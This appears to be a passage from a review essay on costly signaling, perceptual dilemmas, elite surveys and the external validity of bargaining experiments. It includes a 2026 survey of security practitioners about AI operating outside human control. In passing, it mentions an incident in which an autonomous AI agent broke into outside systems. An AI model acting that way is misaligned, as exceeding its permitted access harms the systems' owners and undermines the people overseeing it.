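### Costs that come later or can be recovered

*Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) describes sinking costs as vital to how scholars understand crisis bargaining, but Quek points out that policymakers rarely cite this logic when they send signals. The role of audience costs is also in doubt. In 2012, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs had played a crucial role in any of them.

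Fearon described two mechanisms of costly signaling, and Quek argues that the theory overlooked two others. A signal's cost can come now or later, and it can be fixed or depend on whether the sender follows through, which makes four combinations.

| | Fixed cost | Cost depends on whether the sender follows through |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Paid later** | Installment costs | Tied-hands costs |

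Installment costs are fixed costs that the sender will pay in the future. If the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek cites a total of $384 million for building nuclear storage at existing airbases, and estimates that keeping 20 warheads at one base costs about $260 million a year. The host and its enemies may care more about the continuing risk of an accident than about the money. An installment-cost signal can lose credibility if others suspect that the sender will stop paying. Sunk costs cannot have this commitment problem because they have already been paid.

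Reducible costs are costs that the sender has already incurred but can offset by carrying out the threat. A state that buys weapons or moves civilians away from a border has borne part of the cost of a war in advance, so fighting would then be less costly. Bomb shelters also reduce what a government stands to lose by fighting, even though they do little to win battles.

This may help explain why some gestures that seem easy to make are persuasive. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on October 22, 1962, he also said that the United States had evacuated the families of its personnel at the Guantanamo naval base. A few days later, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Nikita Khrushchev received this report just before he decided to write his letter of October 26 proposing a peaceful settlement. He had also learned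 that American forces were on high alert and that an American journalist expected an invasion, so it is hard to say how much the hospital report influenced him.

### How much a signal has to cost

Earlier experiments, including the one in the Knesset, compared a costly signal with a costless one or with none, so they could show that a signal worked but not how its effect changed with its cost. In December 2017, Quek tested all four mechanisms at three levels of cost with 1,707 American adults recruited online.

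All participants read that Country X had threatened war if Country Z did not withdraw from a disputed territory. Each then read about one mechanism and one cost, which was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Average rating | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
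| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands costs | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made a threat significantly more credible than no cost when the costs were sunk, tied to backing down, or reducible. For installment costs, the difference in credibility between a cost of 0 and a cost of 10 was not statistically significant (p = 0.147), perhaps because people discount future payments.

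A low-cost signal made X seem more resolved only when the cost was reducible. For each of the other three mechanisms, the average rating was slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at no cost, but the difference was never significant. Participants could see from the scale that X could have incurred a much higher cost. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal could reveal a lack of resolve in this way.

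The special effect of reducible costs may be largely due to Quek's wording. If Z stays, and leaving aside the costs of the war itself, X loses nothing by fighting and 2 by backing down when it has a tied-hands cost of 2. A reducible cost of 2 leads to the same losses, because X has already lost 2 and recovers it by fighting. Participants gave these two signals almost the same rating, 4.18 and 4.04, and the ratings were even closer at a cost of 10.

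The two mechanisms look different because participants rated their costless threats at 4.45 and 3.11, although a threat that costs nothing is the same under either mechanism. The wording alone shifted the average by more than a point, whereas a high sunk cost added only 0.85. This makes it unwise to conclude that a government can impress a rival cheaply as long as it can recover the cost.

The experiment's design also favors the theory in one respect, because participants knew exactly what each signal had cost. Officials have to estimate what a mobilization or a public threat costs a foreign leader, often with little information about that leader's domestic politics.

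### When signaling looks like hesitation

A costly signal might suggest weakness, just as a half-hearted one can. Noam Reich, a political scientist at Yale University, has proposed a theory in which resolved states do not bother to sink costs or create audience costs, so other countries see investing in diplomacy as a sign of hesitation.

This could happen, for example, if war were worth 7 to the resolved government instead of the earlier 2, perhaps because it expects a quick victory. It would then accept a cost of less than 3 for a signal that makes the rival withdraw, while a bluffer would still accept a cost of up to 4. A bluffer would therefore accept any cost that the resolved government would. Only a bluffer would accept a cost of 3.5, so the rival should not treat it as evidence of resolve.

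Costly signals of resolve should be most informative when even a resolved government strongly prefers to avoid war. If a government would be almost as happy to fight as to win a concession, not sending them may be a worse sign than sending them.

### Signals of restraint

A government that wants an agreement usually has to persuade its rival that it will hold back, not that it is willing to fight. Political scientists call this reassurance. Mobilizing to show resolve can make reassurance harder, and so can building bomb shelters, even if the government only wants to protect its people.

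Some of Cooper and Kagel's teams reassured their opponents by cooperating first, at a small loss. This was a costly signal of restraint, but the teams risked little compared with a state that lowers its defenses and may not get a second chance.

Suppose a government can withdraw some troops from a border, and that gaining the rival's trust would be worth 3 to it. Withdrawing makes any government less safe, and an aggressive one also gives up some of what it hoped to gain by attacking. The numbers in the table are invented.

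| | Small withdrawal | Medium withdrawal | Large withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety lost | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Gains from attack given up by an aggressive government | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| **Net benefit to a peaceful government if trusted** | 2.5 | 1 | −1 |
| **Net benefit to an aggressive government if trusted** | 1.5 | −3 | −6 |

Only the medium withdrawal distinguishes a peaceful government from an aggressive one. An aggressive government would be willing to make the small withdrawal to win its rival's trust, and even a peaceful government would find the large one too dangerous. Signals of resolve have less of this problem, because mobilizing or buying weapons usually makes the sender safer against the rival it is trying to impress.

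The receiver's suspicion can remove the middle option. In a survey experiment reported in *Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022), a representative sample of the American public judged another state's military moves. They accepted the mobilization of a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not accept the removal of even a large part as a sign of conciliation. If the rival in the example found only the large withdrawal credible, or found no withdrawal credible, a peaceful government would have no reason to withdraw any troops.

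Kim interprets the result as a negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Sound reasoning could also explain part of the result. A peaceful state seldom has cause to mobilize, but an aggressive one might withdraw troops to lull its rival, since it can send them back later. Suppose 80% of hostile states and 10% of peaceful ones would mobilize in some situation, while 60% of peaceful states and 30% of hostile ones would withdraw. Mobilizing then multiplies the odds that a state is hostile by eight, while withdrawing only doubles the odds that it is peaceful.

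These explanations have different implications for a government that wants to reassure a rival. If people distrust withdrawals because troops can return, a step that is harder to reverse, such as destroying weapons under inspection, should persuade them more. If they give less weight to good news in general, that step might also persuade them less than the government hopes.

The American respondents were ordinary citizens, and the Knesset experiment tested signals of resolve, so neither study shows how officials would read a rival's concession. Officials may know more about what a state gives up by withdrawing, but they bear the blame if they trust the wrong government. If they react as the American respondents did, several conciliatory steps might do little to change their view of a rival, and a single small mobilization might then convince them that the rival was hostile all along.

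## Surveys of which dilemma elites believe they face

The experimenter sets the payoffs in a laboratory game, but whether two rival governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what their leaders want. Their behavior also depends on what each side thinks the other wants, and either side can be wrong. Researchers have tried to learn these preferences and beliefs by asking officials and politicians directly.

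### The perceptual dilemma

During the Cold War, scholars usually modeled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each superpower would rather arm whatever the other did. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) checked this model against survey answers from the US Senate and from stand-ins for Soviet political elites, and reviewed political declarations from both countries. The evidence pointed to what Plous called a perceptual dilemma, in which each side most wanted both to disarm but believed that the other most wanted to arm alone.

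The table shows how a side ranks the four possible outcomes. The first choices define a perceptual dilemma, and the lower ranks are one plausible order.

| | Prisoner's dilemma: real ranking | Perceptual dilemma: real ranking | Perceptual dilemma: ranking the rival imagines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both disarm | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| This side arms alone | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| Both arm | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd |
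| The rival arms alone | 4th | 4th | 4th |

The middle column shows how a player in a stag hunt ranks the outcomes, and the last column shows how a player in a prisoner's dilemma ranks them. In a perceptual dilemma, two players with stag hunt preferences each think the other will defect no matter what. Each knows its own preferences but is wrong about which game they are playing, because the game also depends on the rival's payoffs, which it has misjudged.

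Both dilemmas produce an arms race, so an observer can't tell which one the two sides are in just from what they build. A side that expects its rival to arm regardless does best to arm too, since the worst outcome is to be the only one without weapons. The rival then takes the new weapons as proof of the aims it already suspected.

Reassurance can end an arms race in a perceptual dilemma but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a side in a perceptual dilemma values mutual disarmament at 4, arming alone at 3, mutual armament at 2 and disarming alone at 0. As in any stag hunt, it should cooperate if it is confident enough that its rival will too, which with these values means seeing more than a 2/3 chance that the rival will disarm. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance can even make arming more attractive. If arming alone is worth 5, mutual disarmament 3, mutual armament 1 and disarming alone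 0, a side gains 1 point by arming against an armed rival and 2 points by arming against a disarmed one.

Good intelligence on one side is not enough to end a perceptual dilemma, because each side has to change its view of the other. American spies might learn that Soviet leaders prefer mutual disarmament. But if those leaders still believe the United States wants to arm alone, they will keep arming, and the Americans, knowing this, will too. An act that the rival can see therefore helps more than a secret discovery.

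### Who moves first

In a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1987), Plous tested experimentally whether such an act would work. Some participants played a prisoner's dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma. Their opponent either matched what the participant did ("Status Quo") or cooperated unconditionally for a period before starting to match ("Disarmament Initiatives").

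A strategy that only matched participants' moves kept them competitive in both dilemmas, in their attitudes and emotions as well as their moves. The strategy that opened with unconditional cooperation produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma, as the calculation above would predict.

Matching probably failed because it gives a suspicious player so little information. If a participant arms out of fear, the opponent arms in return, which seems to confirm the fear. If the participant shows restraint, the opponent's matching restraint is hardly more informative, since a calculating opponent might do the same, but unconditional cooperation is harder for a suspicious player to dismiss.

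It also costs something if the rival turns out to be hostile. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a government that disarms for one period while its rival stays armed gets 0 instead of 2. If this wins the rival over, both then disarm and the government gains 2 in each of the n periods that follow. If it fails, the government goes back to arming. With a chance q of success, the first step is worthwhile when

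2nq > 2, or q > 1/n.

Over ten later periods, a chance of success above 10% would be enough if the government can return to its old position after a failure. If one period of restraint would leave it permanently behind, the chance of success has to be much higher.

The experiment shows what would help rivals in a perceptual dilemma, but it can't show that the superpowers were in one, because Plous set the payoffs. That claim rests on the surveys and declarations.

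### Do politicians mean what they say?

Senators' answers are weak evidence of what they prefer, because telling a researcher that mutual disarmament would be best risks little and sounds better than admitting to a wish for superiority. The Soviet evidence is weaker still, because stand-ins can only guess what Soviet leaders wanted, and governments write public declarations to make a good impression.

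This is a serious problem for Plous's conclusion, because two governments in a true prisoner's dilemma might give the same answers, each professing to want peace and accusing the other of wanting an advantage. Suppose 90% of politicians who really prefer mutual disarmament would say so, and 60% of those who prefer to arm alone would falsely claim to prefer it. If we start out thinking the two types are equally common, hearing a politician profess this preference should raise our estimate of the chance that it is sincere from 50% to 60%.

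A politician with hawkish voters might exaggerate their hawkishness rather than their desire for peace, and anyone who wants a larger defense budget has a reason to describe the rival as aggressive. Confidentiality should reduce these temptations, but it can't stop people from thinking better of their own motives than of a rival's.

Australian respondents, including federal parliamentarians, members of the Chamber of Commerce, and army and peace groups, more often thought the superpowers faced a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual dilemma. They often saw both superpowers as aggressive. This is only weak evidence against Plous, because outsiders judge largely by what the two sides do, and that behavior looks alike in both dilemmas.

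Plous showed that the arms race need not have been a prisoner's dilemma, and that some of the people closest to it did not describe it as one. It is unclear whether they were sincere.

### How American experts see China

Researchers who study attitudes to China have mostly asked about threat rather than preferred outcomes. For *The Elusive Consensus* (2026), Lin and Ralston surveyed 255 American policymakers, 231 think tank researchers, 789 academics and 1,931 members of the public in December 2022. The policymakers had worked on national security, trade or development under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump in his first term.

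Respondents rated whether the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building railways, ports and pipelines abroad, "is a threat to US national interest". The scale ran from 0 (not very threatening) to 6 (very threatening). Policymakers' average rating was 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than the other three groups' averages, which were close to neutral. Among policymakers, Republicans rated the threat 1.05 points higher than Democrats did, compared with a party gap of 0.28 points among the public.

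Self-described security experts felt more threatened than others, by about half a point in the think tanks, while East Asia experts felt 0.3 to 0.4 points less threatened. Lin and Ralston attribute this to professional training, though people who already worry about rivals may also be more likely to choose security careers.

The survey included an experiment on reassurance. All respondents read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called concerns about the program's activities in Africa overstated. Lin and Ralston then randomly assigned them to read either no further explanation or one of three reasons. The table shows the main differences they report between respondents who read a reason and those who read none.

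| Reason the minister gave | Change in perceived threat |
|---|---|
| China is waiving and restructuring African countries' debts | −0.50 among think tank researchers |
| The program benefits everyone, including the United States if it joins in | About −0.53 among Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts |
| The program resembles American investment, so it is only fair to allow it | About +0.23 among policymakers and the public |

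The first reason describes a costly signal, because China loses money by forgiving debt. It reassured people in think tanks, but none of the three reasons seemed to reassure policymakers. That is a problem if policymakers are in a perceptual dilemma with China, because they are the people whose minds would have to change.

The sample of policymakers is too small to be sure of this. An even split would put about 64 people in each version. If their ratings typically varied by 1.5 points around the average, the study could easily miss a real improvement of half a point, and chance alone would often produce a difference of 0.23. Lin and Ralston also looked at many combinations of message and subgroup, some of which would show an effect by chance. The large gap in threat between policymakers and everyone else is a safer finding than any effect of the messages.

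The reaction to the appeal for fairness still deserves further study. Lin and Ralston suggest that a country that doesn't regard its rival as an equal will think a request for equal treatment asks too much. They add that Chinese officials often describe fairness as a condition for trade talks, so American negotiators will keep hearing this appeal.

A rating of the threat from one program can't show which game respondents think they are in. Someone who rates the threat at 6 may believe that China wants an advantage at America's expense, a belief people hold in both the prisoner's dilemma and the perceptual dilemma. To tell the two dilemmas apart, we would also need to know what respondents wanted for their own country.

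### What national security practitioners think about AI

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) come closer to that question in *AI and the Future of National Security*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and the Forecasting Research Institute. They sent 350 invitations and collected answers from 111 people between April 30 and July 15, 2026. The respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries, and 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

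| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median of 33%, with the middle half of answers between 15% and 75% |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said 10% or more; most said less |
| Highest risk of catastrophe that society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% said below 1%, 26% said 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain |
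| Speed of AI development or safety | 38% balanced, 32% toward safety, 29% toward speed |
| Effect of AI on the risk of US-China escalation | 54% said it would increase the risk, 7% said it would reduce it, and 27% were uncertain |
| Should the US pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons? | 61% yes, 10% no, 17% uncertain |

Respondents were also cautious about how governments deploy AI. Their top concern about military AI was that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can control. Nearly all (96%) said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 56% supported a ban on lethal systems that act without human authorization. Only 10% wanted developers to prioritize systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous.

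Some of the published summaries claim more than these answers support. The report's foreword describes respondents as already favoring caution over speed, but the two sides differ by only three or four people. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) reports that Mariami Tkeshelashvili described respondents at the launch event as "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. But their median estimate was 33%, so at least half thought this probably would not happen.

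Of the 111 respondents, 56 gave definite answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk they considered acceptable. Among those 56, 61% (about 34 people) put the risk at or above their own limit. That includes nine people whose two answers fell in the same range; 45% of the 56 put the risk in a higher range than their limit.

The sample may lean toward people who worry about AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, and warn that this probably attracted people who already thought AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. But events since the survey may have made practitioners more worried. Mauro recounts that the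 survey closed just before an autonomous AI agent broke into outside systems in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

### Mutual restraint or a lead?

The 61% of these practitioners who support arms control could believe they are in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also sign a treaty and then break it if there were no way to enforce it. The question was about AI-enabled weapons, so a respondent could also support such a treaty and still want the United States to build the most powerful general-purpose AI first.

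To tell the two games apart, a researcher would have to ask respondents what they would want if the rival held back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to artificial superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. On this view, a state that believed its rival would not build superintelligence would choose not to build it either.

Whether an official would agree depends partly on how likely they think a disaster is. As an illustration, let mutual restraint be worth 0, a safe lead 10 and a catastrophe −90. If c is the chance that building superintelligence alone ends in catastrophe, a lead is better than mutual restraint when

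10(1 − c) − 90c > 0, or c < 10%.

An official who thinks an American lead would add a 3% risk of catastrophe prefers the lead to mutual restraint, and one who puts that risk at 20% prefers restraint. If both would still rather build than let the rival build alone, the first is in a prisoner's dilemma and the second is in a stag hunt, even though they value every outcome the same way. The practitioners' estimates of catastrophe fell on both sides of 10%, so a group like this could easily contain both kinds of player. Their estimates are only a rough guide because they covered AI from any source, not the risk that an American lead would add.

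The question about acceptable risk comes closest to the missing question, because respondents had to weigh catastrophe against the benefits of leadership. Someone who thinks the risk is higher than they would accept might prefer mutual restraint. But they might also think that China will go ahead whatever the United States does, in which case giving up the lead would remove little of the risk. The question did not specify what China would do.

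Neither Lin and Ralston nor Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report asking respondents whether they would prefer mutual restraint in AI to an American lead, or which of the two they think Chinese officials would prefer. A survey could ask the first question directly: "If inspectors could confirm that China was not building superintelligence, should the United States build it?" Practitioners would probably disagree with each other, since in their written comments on AI some stressed winning the competition, while others wanted to move resources into arms control even if that reduced capability.

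The second question would show whether Americans think China wants a lead, but only Chinese officials' answers could show whether that belief is wrong. Both recent surveys covered only Americans, while Plous at least had stand-ins for the other side.

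## Whether the results carry over to negotiations between states

The legislators, officers and officials in these studies knew they were taking part in research, and no treaty depended on their answers. Their behavior shows how real negotiators would act only if the participants resemble those negotiators and the task resembles a negotiation. Researchers have often compared elites with ordinary people but have seldom compared an experiment with an actual negotiation.

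### Elites and the public in the same experiments

Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) pooled 26 studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on political elites and ordinary people. The studies contained 162 treatments, the features that an experimenter varies at random, such as whether a rival state in a scenario has mobilized its troops. Kertzer tested whether each treatment changed elites' answers by a different amount from the public's. The difference was statistically significant for 39 treatments. Some of 162 comparisons would look significant by chance, so he corrected for the number of tests, which left 19 significant differences, or 12% of the treatments.

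Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of 5,741 leaders and 20,479 members of the American public in surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the two groups' views ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from who becomes an elite rather than from the experience of holding office. But a rival government has to deal with elites as they are, so the unadjusted figures are a better guide to how closely negotiators' views will match the public's.

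In *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) rechecked the experiments. They removed 23 treatments that they judged to be placebos, nonpolitical, or only checks that a treatment had registered. They then combined similar treatments from the same study, which makes the estimates more precise.

| Comparisons included | Number | Elites and public differed, after correction |
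|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's original set | 162 | 19 (12%) |
| After the exclusions | 139 | 16 (12%) |
| After combining similar treatments | 90 | 21 (23%) |
| Treatment significantly moved the public | 28 | 12 (43%) |
| Treatment significantly moved elites | 30 | 19 (63%) |

Guntermann and Lenz accept that Kertzer's finding survives the exclusions and the pooling, although the share of significant differences doubled. They are more worried that most of the treatments seem to have had no effect on anyone. (They count the 28 and the 30 out of both 139 and 162 treatments, which would be about a fifth, but their charts appear to use the 90 combined comparisons, which would be a third.) If participants skim a scenario and miss the sentence about the mobilization, neither elites nor the public will react to it, and the two groups will look alike. Only 13 of the treatments included a check on whether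 participants had noticed or believed them.

Small samples can hide a difference too. Suppose a treatment raises support for a treaty by 10 percentage points among the public and has no effect on elites. A study includes 1,000 members of the public and 100 elites, and half of each group receives the treatment. If opinion is roughly evenly split, the estimated effect for elites has a standard error of about 10 points, and the study would fail to detect the difference between the groups about five times in six.

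The 63% figure is biased in the other direction. If a treatment affects nobody, a small elite sample will still produce a "significant" effect one time in twenty. Elites will then seem to differ from the public, provided the public sample is large enough to show that the treatment had no effect. Among 139 such treatments, about seven would appear to have moved elites, so some of the 19 differences could have arisen this way. The true rate at which elites and the public respond differently probably lies between 12% and 63%, a range too wide to substitute students for officials with confidence.

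### Similar responses and different levels

Even if elites and the public responded identically to every treatment, they could still behave very differently. For example, inspections might raise cooperation from 30% to 40% among students and from 60% to 70% among diplomats. Kertzer's method would show no difference because the effect is 10 points in both groups, yet the diplomats cooperate far more. Diplomats could also cooperate far less than students, at 10% without inspections and 20% with them.

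Guntermann and Lenz looked at this indirectly by comparing elites and the public in the control groups of each experiment. The correlation between the two groups' average answers was 0.87, so elites tended to score high on the same questions as the public. Their levels could still differ, because the correlation would be 1 even if elites scored exactly 20 points higher on every question.

In one experiment, officers and students differed in both respects. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, gave American military officers and students the same decision about counterterrorism technology. The report behind the article, *Decision Making Under Conditions of Uncertainty* (Vedlitz, Mintz and colleagues, 2005), describes 50 officers at the National Defense University, mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels, and 46 undergraduates in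 Milwaukee. Participants could fund border sensors, environmental monitors or local emergency responders, or do nothing. A computer grid rated each option on military, economic and political grounds and recorded which of the 12 ratings a participant opened.

Sixteen of the students and four of the officers chose to do nothing, the option with the highest total rating in the grid. Officers opened an average of 9.0 of the 12 pieces of information, and students opened 11.3. Most officers (82%) and 60% of students settled for an option that seemed good enough instead of searching for the best. Mintz adds in *The Pentagon Computerized Process Tracing Experiment* that officers fixed on one option and in many cases ignored critical information.

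The researchers told half of each group that the technology would almost certainly work, and told the rest that scientists doubted it. They scored each search from −1 (comparing all the options on one criterion at a time) to +1 (studying one option at a time).

| Average search score | Technology certain to work | Technology uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| Officers | −0.17 | 0.42 |

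The same news moved officers and students in opposite directions, although the result for students is borderline (p = 0.07). Studying students alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about how officers handle uncertainty. But the officers took part online and the students in a computer laboratory, so the setting may have contributed to the difference. Participants also faced no opponent. In dealings between states, a preference for action could make an officer quicker to retaliate against a suspected violation, or to sign an agreement when the alternative is more deadlock.

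### The dispute over laboratory games

The argument about setting began in economics. In 2007 Steven Levitt and John List argued that laboratory games tend to exaggerate how unselfish people are. In their model, a person's satisfaction from an action has a moral part and a money part:

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v),

where a is the action, v is the size of the stakes, n stands for the social norms that apply, and s is how closely others are watching. Suppose a student could gain $2 by cheating a partner, and would feel $3 worth of discomfort at doing so in front of a researcher. The student cooperates. If the gain were $2,000 and the discomfort rose only to $500, the same student would cheat. Levitt and List added that the people who choose to enter a market or profession may differ from those who volunteer for experiments.

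Part of their evidence came from List's study of sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers repaid a generous price with a better card, but at a real card show, dealers with little reputation to protect reciprocated much less.

Colin Camerer replied that nobody had repeatedly shown laboratory results failing in the field when the experiment closely matched the field setting. He reanalyzed the card dealers' behavior and found weaker evidence of a gap between the two settings than List had reported. He also objected to treating "the field" as one place, because a result from a card show has to be generalized to apply to a labor market, just as a laboratory result does.

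Psychologists have also argued about whether laboratory results carry over to other settings. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, a researcher named Mitchell advises judging this "finding by finding, setting by setting". In political science, Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) noted that concern about realism had produced a wave of field experiments, but almost no evidence on whether laboratory results differ from theirs. Coppock and Green (2015) write that field experiments usually test a real intervention on the people who would ordinarily encounter it, often without telling them that its effects are being studied. Researchers can do this with campaign mail, but they can't randomly assign two governments to a treaty.

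Camerer's defense applies to an experiment only to the extent that the experiment resembles the setting in question, and one round of bargaining over $100 has little in common with treaty talks. Even a reader who agrees with him therefore has to ask how each difference would affect the results.

### Larger stakes

A responder who turns down a fifth of the money gives up $2 when the total is $10 and $82 when it is $410. If the pleasure of punishing a stingy proposer grows more slowly than this loss, responders should refuse less often as the stakes rise.

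Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, found that the size of the stakes affects whether responders reject offers. Their experiment in northeast India used sums of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, the last worth about $410. Responders rejected only one of 24 offers at the highest stake, compared with more than a quarter at the next highest, according to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)*, a 2015 summary of the study. Earlier experiments had missed this effect, perhaps because few proposers make low offers, so responders seldom face them. Andersen and colleagues designed their game to produce many low offers.

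Stakes have less effect on proposers. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants and found that larger stakes had almost no effect on ultimatum offers (0.02 standard deviations). When the other player could not refuse, larger stakes reduced giving slightly (0.14 standard deviations). Larney and colleagues had expected this difference because a proposer whose offer can be refused also has more to lose when the stakes are larger. In the Indian experiment, however, proposers offered smaller shares of larger sums.

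These results suggest that elites bargaining over $100 refuse low offers more readily than governments would refuse a valuable treaty. That inference depends on the person who refuses bearing the loss, but a president who rejects a climate agreement personally bears very little of the country's loss and may gain votes.

Larger stakes might also make people less willing to cooperate. Larney and colleagues cite one study that found no effect of stakes on cooperation or punishment in a public goods game, and another in which people entrusted a smaller share of their money to a partner when the sums were larger. An arms agreement involves both kinds of choice, since each side contributes to a common benefit and leaves itself exposed to the other. The largest sums in any of these games are tiny compared with a country's security.

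In most experiments, two players divide money that the researcher has just given them, and both know the total. People give less when they have earned the money, and offer less when the other player doesn't know the total. Governments tend to regard their territory and arsenals as their own, and they rarely know what a deal is worth to the other side. For both reasons, their opening offers may be less generous than those in the laboratory.

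In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 college students in Nairobi for four well-known errors of reasoning, offering no reward, a normal reward or a very large one. The very large reward made students take 40% longer but improved their answers only slightly or not at all. The study did not test overconfidence, but the result is a reason to doubt that officials lose such biases merely because a decision is important.

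### Anonymity, time and talk

Players in most games do not know who their partner is and will never meet them again. Governments know which government they are dealing with and remember how it behaved before. A state that wants partners in future has reason to keep its word, as the card dealers with reputations did. But knowing who the partner is can also reduce cooperation. Politicians offered less to members of an opposing party, and Swiss officers trusted other platoons less than their own. Knowing each other should therefore help allies cooperate more than it helps rivals.

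Behavior also depends on who is watching. Levitt and List assumed that scrutiny makes people behave better, and a researcher's presence may well do so, but expecting to face teammates nearly doubled competition among the Southampton students. A negotiator's audience includes both foreign partners, who reward restraint, and people at home, who may punish it.

Negotiations can last for years, which gives the parties time to build trust and respond to violations. But leaders may leave office before an agreement ends. Suppose a treaty has a 90% chance of surviving each year, and a leader who cares only about results while in office has a 70% chance of remaining there. For that leader, the chance of another round is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Sustaining cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 requires a chance of at least 0.5, so 0.63 is enough. If the payoff for mutual defection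 rises from 1 to 2, the requirement rises to 0.67, and 0.63 is too low. For a government that also cared about its successors' results, the chance would be 0.9, which meets both requirements.

Conversation is one of the strongest influences on cooperation in the laboratory, and diplomats talk far more than most experimental subjects can. Talking should therefore help states too, though the state legislators who played for public universities hardly responded to discussion. Students who talk before a prisoner's dilemma usually have nothing to hide except whether they mean to keep their word, and the experimenter then tells them exactly what their partner did. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list problems that rival states face: deliberate misrepresentation, poor intelligence, misreading of the other side's moves, and weak control over their own organizations.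 The Amsterdam experiment with mistaken moves covers only a small part of these problems, and the mistakes made representatives less generous.

### Approval at home

A player in an ultimatum game can accept an offer alone, but two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty before a president can ratify it. A requirement like this should reduce the number of deals and change the terms of those that are still reached. Suppose two governments are dividing 100 points, and each would accept as few as 40. Both would accept any division that gives the first government between 40 and 60. If the first government's legislature insists on at least 55, the other side can get at most 45, down from 60. If the other side's legislature then insists on at least 50, no division satisfies both legislatures.

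Tough legislators at home can improve a negotiator's terms if a deal is still possible. Robert Putnam called this kind of bargaining a two-level game in 1988 because each negotiator plays against both a foreign counterpart and a domestic audience.

Negotiators can also misjudge what people at home will accept. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) compared surveys conducted between 2004 and 2024 of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. Elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. In the example, a negotiator who believed the legislature would insist on 65, when it wanted 55, would turn down an offer of 58 that everyone could have accepted. Elites might know more about legislators, whose votes decide ratification, than about the public.

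### Acting for a country

A minister who makes a generous concession gives away something that belongs to other people. That could weaken the moral reward for generosity in Levitt and List's model, or replace it with a duty to get as much as possible for the minister's own citizens. Either way, representing a country should make people bargain harder. The discontinuity effect is another reason to expect this, at least when the two sides have little experience of each other.

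In the group experiments, having to answer to one's own side seemed to matter more than being responsible for other people's money, but no one has tested this with real delegations.

### Leaders who sought power

Heads of government have won many contests to reach office, and people who enjoy winning may be more likely to enter those contests. Such people would probably compete harder with foreign rivals, though an ambitious leader may also want to be remembered for a historic agreement.

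In five experiments, Curtis Bram tested whether American politicians are more willing than ordinary people to entrench their own party's power. Local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing. Willingness was strongest among committed ideologues, people who saw their opponents as especially threatening, and politicians in highly competitive districts.

This is evidence against the idea that politics selects unusually power-hungry people, at least at the local and state level. It also suggests that a politician's circumstances can matter as much as character. A leader who faces a close election and sees a rival country as a serious threat may seize an advantage that the same leader would pass up in safer times. However, local politicians are very different from presidents, and holding on to power against a domestic opponent is different from breaking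 a treaty.

### The disarmament talks of the 1950s

The historical record includes features of real negotiations that laboratory experiments leave out, but researchers can't vary them one at a time. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista 1990) uses the Soviet-American talks of the mid-1950s to test two theories of how concessions lead to agreement. The theories are tit for tat and GRIT, a plan by the psychologist Charles Osgood in which one side announces a series of modest concessions, carries them out, and invites the other side to respond.

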